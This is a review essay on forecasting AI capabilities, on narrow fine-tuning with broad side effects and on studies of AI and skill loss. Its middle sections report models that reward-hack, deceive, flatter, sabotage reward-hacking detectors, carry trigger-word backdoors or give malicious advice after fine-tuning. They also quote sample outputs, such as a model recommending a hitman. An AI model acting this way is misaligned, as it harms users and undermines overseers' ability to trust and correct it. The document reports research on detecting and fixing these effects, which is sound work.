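In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting a similar curve, with compute as the only variable, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

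OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's programming ability, measured by its pass rate on a set of problems called HumanEval. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

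This is better evidence than most forecasters can offer, because OpenAI recorded the predictions before it knew the result. But OpenAI chose which tasks to report, and its method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. If no small model solves a problem, there is no trend to extend, and those are the problems where a wholly new ability would show up. OpenAI noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, in a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

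Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described this mixture a year earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Their main example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Loss fell smoothly over the same range. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it, so a model's arithmetic can improve sharply while the average hardly changes.

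Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, added that developers may not know what a model can do even after training it, because it accepts any input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also saw a problem with incentives. A developer who can calculate what a larger model will cost, and roughly how much better it will be, has good reason to build one, but can't use the same calculation to predict what people will do with it.

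### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases like GPT-3's addition. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical graph, performance stays near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises steeply.

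GPT-3's developers, who knew the model best, once mistook a lack of scale for a flaw in its design. In the Word in Context test, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. The developers suspected the model's design or its training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, and it scored well above chance.

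*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and a mistake on one step does not affect the others. If the model's accuracy on each step is *p*, its chance of completing the task is *p*^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
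|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A researcher who records only complete successes sees almost no change as accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the success rate rises from about a third to nine tenths, even though accuracy per step improves gradually throughout. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers to addition problems, the sudden jump became a steady improvement with model size.

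Forecasters can see this rise coming by measuring success on the individual steps. But a user who needs all ten steps gains little from a program that gets seven right and then makes a mistake, so what people can do with the model changes abruptly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. A bookkeeping program that completes 35% of its jobs is a nuisance, while one that completes 90% may replace a clerk. The same applies to someone who wants a program's help with a ten-step attack on a computer network.

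A forecaster also has to know the number of steps and estimate the accuracy of each one precisely. For a ten-step task, estimating 0.97 per step instead of 0.99 lowers the predicted success rate from 90% to 74%. If the task has a hundred steps, the same steep rise comes at a higher per-step accuracy, with about 37% success at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and colleagues had already written that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise, and some of the jumps they reported were on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit.

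Later experiments suggest that scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained on addition in runs that differed only in their random starting values. Their results on an addition test fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a developer who knows a model's size and training data can at best estimate the probability that it will have a particular ability.

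*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct answer more probability than any of the wrong ones. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, which they cannot work out from the trend in the correct answer's probability.

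### How often forecasts for specific tasks fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined an earlier study that had measured models of different sizes on 46 well-known tests. It counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to show one clearly, or rose suddenly.

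They also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and three of them showed different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one team's scores changed direction as loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The teams had set up the test differently, for example in the number of answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range.

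The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models, so it does not measure how often large companies' forecasts about their best models fail. Performance on a task can also depart from a straight line and still be roughly predictable, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulty. Still, their result means that a developer cannot assume a trend exists for a new task without checking, and this check is impossible for tasks that nobody has thought of.

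Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size or design. In practice, they often change the data too. They also train models further after the initial stage, to follow instructions or solve problems, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this produces large differences between models with similar compute. It therefore estimates the score that only the best models with a given amount of compute reach, rather than a typical score. This kind of estimate is useful to someone worried about a dangerous ability, since a single model with that ability may be enough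 to do harm.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer may also know that a model can do something harmful without knowing how often it will. If one request in 100,000 produces the harmful behaviour, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, but a million requests will produce it about ten times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from tests in which the behaviour never appears.

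A model's answers vary, so the same request can produce a refusal on most attempts and a harmful answer on a few. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a small test. They use the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about one time in 60.

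To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave these requests to four of Anthropic's models, hid most of the results, and predicted them from the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

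A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate can be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than reading thousands of answers. In a smaller test with full answers, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

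Two assumptions limit the method more seriously. The first is that requests after release will resemble those in the test, but people who want harmful answers change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not study this. The second is that the developer has named the behaviour in advance. The method can therefore roughly estimate the size of a known danger, early enough for the developer to fix the model or delay its release, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody has listed.

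### Capability trends in late 2026

Broad measures of ability have kept rising steadily. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 181 in September 2027, which is a reasonable guess given the record so far. But the index is an average, like loss, so nobody can tell from a score of 181 which new tasks a model will be able to do.

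METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If each step of a task has the same small chance of failure, halving that chance roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete in half of its attempts, so small gains in reliability can lengthen the horizon a great deal. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours, which was above the existing trend. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked.

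By May 2026, the estimated time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Researchers can still extrapolate the trend, but they cannot check whether the newest models follow it.

The forecast also depends heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth at the faster rate gives about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, while the slower rate gives about 58 hours. METR later revised its calculation, cutting recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the gap between the two forecasts.

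### From an ability to its effects

Correctly forecasting a model's abilities is only the first step in forecasting its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse: the first system with an ability appears, people use it widely, and its use measurably changes work, security or the economy. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

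The delay between these events can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But wide use does not guarantee the expected result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. Some harms do not require wide use, since one group with a model that can break into computer networks can do damage without any visible effect on economic statistics.

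Most tests of ability measure the program alone, so a hospital can't use the trend in a diagnostic aid's accuracy to predict how well its doctors will diagnose without the aid.

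## Experiments on models: narrow training with wide side effects

Before releasing a language model, developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job, and any of these changes can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Such side effects are easier to study in models than in people, because a researcher can copy a model exactly, fine-tune only one copy, and put the same question to both a thousand times. The untouched copy shows how the model would have answered without the fine-tuning, a comparison that studies in clinics and schools usually lack. If the answers differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same training, the fine-tuning caused the difference. The experiment does not show how often developers train models in that way, or whether the side effect matters to users.

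### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known side effect of this kind was discovered by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe experiments they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

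Betley and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user look through her medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make her woozy. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and said that AI should enslave humans when asked for its thoughts about AI. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its makers, or people in general, would want. By this standard, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

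Another copy of GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with human values and one for coherence. Betley and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values.

They also trained comparison models to find out what caused the change. One learned from secure code. Another learned to comply with harmful requests, a change known as jailbreaking. A third learned from the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class on computer security. None of these models showed similar broad misbehaviour. Flawed code alone cannot be the cause, because the third model learned from identical code and only the request differed.

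Training on data other than code can have the same effect. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on number sequences from a model told to be evil. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Other teams produced the effect by training models on bad advice about medicine, law and money. Betley and colleagues summarise some of these results in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, and the rates of misalignment vary widely.

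| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful medical advice | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful legal advice | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful legal advice | 5% |

Smaller models are mostly less affected. GPT-4o-mini, for example, showed almost no misalignment after training on insecure code. But some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in Python code, like the training examples. A developer who asks only ordinary questions could miss the problem.

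The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions. One of the journal's referees pointed out that on 48 additional questions that the team had preregistered, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had since given misaligned answers to those questions much more often. They added that the exact rate matters less than whether the effect exists, because a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

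### Whether anyone expected it

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. When the team first released its results, it also described a survey in which researchers had rated how surprising each of a long list of possible findings would be. The list included the real findings, which the researchers rated as highly surprising. Intelligibberish's blog article *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) claims that the survey took place before the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an accidental discovery. A surprise rating is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but mixing the real results with invented ones makes it harder for people to claim that they knew all along.

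One of the journal's referees called the result very surprising, while another argued that earlier work had already made it easy to explain. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, a pattern that researchers can strengthen or weaken. If a narrow set of examples weakens this pattern, the model will stop refusing in every subject. But the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. They also gave malicious answers to harmless questions, which a loss of refusal does not explain. Experts can sometimes explain an effect afterwards even though none of them foresaw it.

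Researchers might have been able to foresee the effect with the right measurements. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that this activity could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. But they already knew which effect to look for, and the developers of a new training method would not.

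### A general character instead of a narrow habit

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever character best fits the new examples. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model's answers come from a helpful character 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful character secretly writes flawed code in 2% of its answers, and the malicious one does so in 80%, or 40 times as often. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's share from 1% to about 29%, and a second raises it to about 94%.

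If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters will supply it about equally often, so the examples give no evidence about which one is answering and the shares stay the same. This matches the comparison with the computer security class. Fine-tuning doesn't follow the rule exactly, and GPT-4o's 20% is far below what the calculation would suggest. But the calculation does show that the request can matter even if the model doesn't understand anyone's intentions.

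In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported direct evidence for the explanation from inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. They compared the model before and after it learned from bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. They then raised or lowered each feature's activity to see whether the answers changed. Ten features had a strong effect. The one with the largest effect responded to text in which morally dubious characters speak, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it made the misaligned versions behave better.

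These researchers changed the feature themselves, so their result shows that it influences the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. They found similar misalignment when they trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score gives far less detail than a written example, so this finding suggests the malicious character was already in the model. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning.

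Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four models with public parameters. By raising single features, they made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that might account for these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

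However, a single evil character is probably too simple an explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Independently trained models have similar patterns of internal activity, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the same parts of each model produce the behaviour.

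### Reversing the effect, and later doubts

Wang and colleagues also found that repairing the damage took little data. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers in the tests, so it gave early warning of the problem. Although nobody foresaw emergent misalignment, these results suggest that a developer who looked for it could detect and correct it.

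*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes the repair look less certain. The researchers reproduced the original effect by training a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then alternated between good and bad advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and a second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the bad advice affected the model again. A developer who had stopped at the first result might have believed that the good examples had made the model resistant to bad advice. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it does show that an irrelevant feature of the examples can make a model appear repaired.

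*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how a repaired model may also pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue. Betley and colleagues had deliberately built models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger word.

The usual way of measuring the effect also has problems. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of training data. They argue that the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the questions, the grading model and the cut-off scores, and can count a loss of ability as malice. Models with similar overall rates also misbehaved in quite different ways. The percentages in the table above are therefore good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of how dangerous each model would be.

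The experiments also don't show how often developers cause broad misalignment by accident. Few would train a product on 6,000 answers that are all harmful. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Most of the bad examples in these experiments also came from other models. Benign text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Unwanted changes in character do reach the public, as OpenAI's excessively flattering GPT-4o update did in 2025, but a laboratory rate of 20% is not an estimate of how often they occur.

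### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training examples that produce emergent misalignment are recognisably bad, so a developer could in principle find and remove them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported a side effect that such checks would miss. Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model because this is cheaper than training from scratch. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a student on what remained, so the student never saw the instruction or the animal's name.

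When researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal or tree, it named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. These figures come from a Nature Asia press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Training on code instead of numbers also passed on the preference. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the signal depends on details of the model's internal structure rather than on any meaning a person could detect in the numbers.

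Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves each of the model's large tables of numbers, *W*₀, as it is and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)·*BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow tables, the rank *r* sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together contain 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

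Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and weak when the rank was very low or high. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. One interpretation is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it chooses. With a small update, the student could most easily reproduce those digits by adopting the preference too, while a larger update would let it learn the digits separately.

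The transfer also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. The word "wolf" appeared in 50% of one student's answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% when the test had no opening instruction, compared with about 9% before training. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

Their title, however, claims more than the experiments establish. They worked with models whose parameters are public, and found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues did in such models. But Cloud and colleagues' main results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it could still occur in practice, because many developers use LoRA for its low cost.

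### Learning to cheat

In the experiments on code and advice, researchers supplied the bad behaviour themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to raise its score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a programming exercise checks whether a set of tests finishes without an error, the model can write a command that ends the program before the tests run.

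MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about such tricks, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. They then trained it on programming exercises from Anthropic's own production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in unrelated tests, in ways that nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

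Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked on longer tasks by itself. Three countermeasures worked better:

- They prevented the cheating, so that the model never received a reward for it.
- They used a wider variety of situations in the safety training.
- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, a method called inoculation prompting.

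Inoculation prompting sounds perverse because it permits the behaviour that developers do not want. The model still cheats, but it no longer learns to associate cheating with being a bad character. Similarly, the model in the earlier experiment did not become malicious when the user had asked for flawed code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a 75–90% reduction in misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction already brings out the unwanted trait, so training has less to change. In its experiments, treated models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally. In one test, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish had the side effect of changing how strongly it learned to write in capital letters.

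*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same link between cheating and wider misalignment, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. Inoculation prompting brought misalignment in the cheating models close to the level in models that had never cheated. The study also tested whether invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour would have the same effect. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but learning to cheat still made it more widely misaligned. A developer who tested this remedy by asking the model what it believed would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

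Other results are weaker. Wang and colleagues had trained models to cheat on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment on their main test. In 2026, researchers tried to repeat Anthropic's result with publicly available models. Several models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misbehaviour appeared in only some runs, and some models cheated freely while showing almost none. The differences might come from the choice of model, the exercises or the invented documents, but nobody has yet separated these causes. Learning to cheat can worsen a model's wider behaviour, but a developer who discovers cheating cannot assume that this has happened.

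### Safety training that weakens the model

Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Training a model to reason had made it more willing to give harmful answers. Further training on safety examples reversed this but lowered its accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Training on examples of almost immediate refusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy fell by roughly 30 percentage points. Examples with longer reasoning reduced accuracy by only about 7 points but left many more harmful answers. A team that measured only harmful answers would therefore have chosen the quick refusals, despite the larger drop in accuracy.

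How much ability a model loses in safety training depends on the method, and developers can often reduce the loss. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that training a model on people's preferences lowered its scores on several standard tests, and that mixing some of the original training text back in restored much of what was lost. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reported in 2025 that reasoning models could learn to refuse harmful requests through LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's weights. The models became about as safe as they did with full fine-tuning and lost little of their reasoning ability. These results are evidence against the idea that safety training always reduces ability, but a developer has to measure both to know whether a particular method has avoided the loss.

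Preference training also appears to make a model's answers less varied. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared models trained this way with models that had only imitated good examples. The preference-trained models handled unfamiliar requests better, but their answers to any one request were much more alike. The models were small by today's standards, but both groups started from the same model, so the difference can be attributed to the training.

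*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, found similar uniformity in a much larger and more recent group of models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from different companies mostly described time as a river or a weaver. But finished models differ in many ways, and often share training text or learn from one another's output, so the study cannot show how much of the sameness comes from preference training. It also did not measure whether people who use these models begin to write alike.

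At least some of the variety survives the training. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers, with an estimate of how likely each one was. They reported that, without retraining, its creative writing became about 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for a single answer. But most people ask for a single answer and will usually get the typical one.

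## Experiments with people: help now, losses later

To find out how an AI program affects its users' own abilities, researchers usually give it to some participants, chosen at random, and measure how everyone performs. Then they take the program away and test everyone again.

In the last step, researchers compare former users with people who never had the program. Comparing former users with their own scores from when they had the program would be misleading, because almost anyone does worse after losing a useful tool, and that drop shows only that the tool helped. The program has left its users worse off if they also do worse than the people who never had it.

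### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils, in about fifty classes at one school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on exercises, and then they sat an exam without notes or computers. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the exercises.

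The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails in its instructions. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each exercise and a list of common mistakes, and the model had instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

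An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each program. Adding them together gives these scores out of 100:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only the textbook, though the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. For GPT Tutor, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. GPT Tutor's guardrails therefore removed most of the harm, but its pupils apparently learned no more than those with only a textbook, even though their practice scores were more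 than twice as high.

Bastani and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the loss. The first is that pupils learned wrong methods from GPT Base, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers. But pupils did not do noticeably worse on exam problems that matched the exercises it often got wrong. The second is that pupils copied its answers without working through them. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who followed the steps should have caught many of the arithmetic errors. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and pupils had a good reason to ask because practice scores counted towards their grades.

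The pupils did not notice what had happened, so a school that relied on a pupil survey would have found nothing wrong. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

The pupils did not foresee the loss, but the researchers suspected the danger before they began, so they built a version with guardrails, GPT Tutor, which largely prevented it. However, GPT Tutor worked in a classroom where a teacher and a member of staff stopped pupils from opening other websites. A pupil at home who wants the answer can close the tutor and ask an ordinary chatbot.

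The gain in practice can outweigh the loss if pupils have the program often enough later. Suppose that they have it for a share *q* of their future problems, and that the differences in the table persist. They gain 13.7 points on those problems and lose 5.4 on the rest, so their average score is higher than the control group's if

13.7*q* > 5.4(1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 28%, so by this calculation the tool looks worthwhile for anyone who will usually have it. But a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics as well as produce answers, and because the program is wrong half the time, its users need to be able to recognize its mistakes.

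### Software engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with working adults as part of a research programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

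In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 engineers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This is especially worrying in light of Bainbridge's argument about automation, because people who supervise a machine need to notice when it has gone wrong.

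The reported loss was 17% in both experiments, but the two figures are not comparable. The Turkish pupils scored 5.4 points lower than their control group on a 100-point scale, which was 17% of that group's score. The engineers scored 17 points lower than theirs, also on a 100-point scale, which was about a quarter of that group's score. Cohen's *d* puts such differences on a common scale by dividing them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. It was 0.74 for the engineers and about 0.2 for the pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer without the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen engineer with it about 70% of the time. For the pupils, the figure is about 55%.

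The estimate for the engineers is much less precise, because each group had only 26 people. The result is compatible with a *d* anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people had produced a *d* of 1.7, and Shen and Tamkin assumed half of that when they planned the main experiment.

They also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups by how they used it.

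| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
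| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

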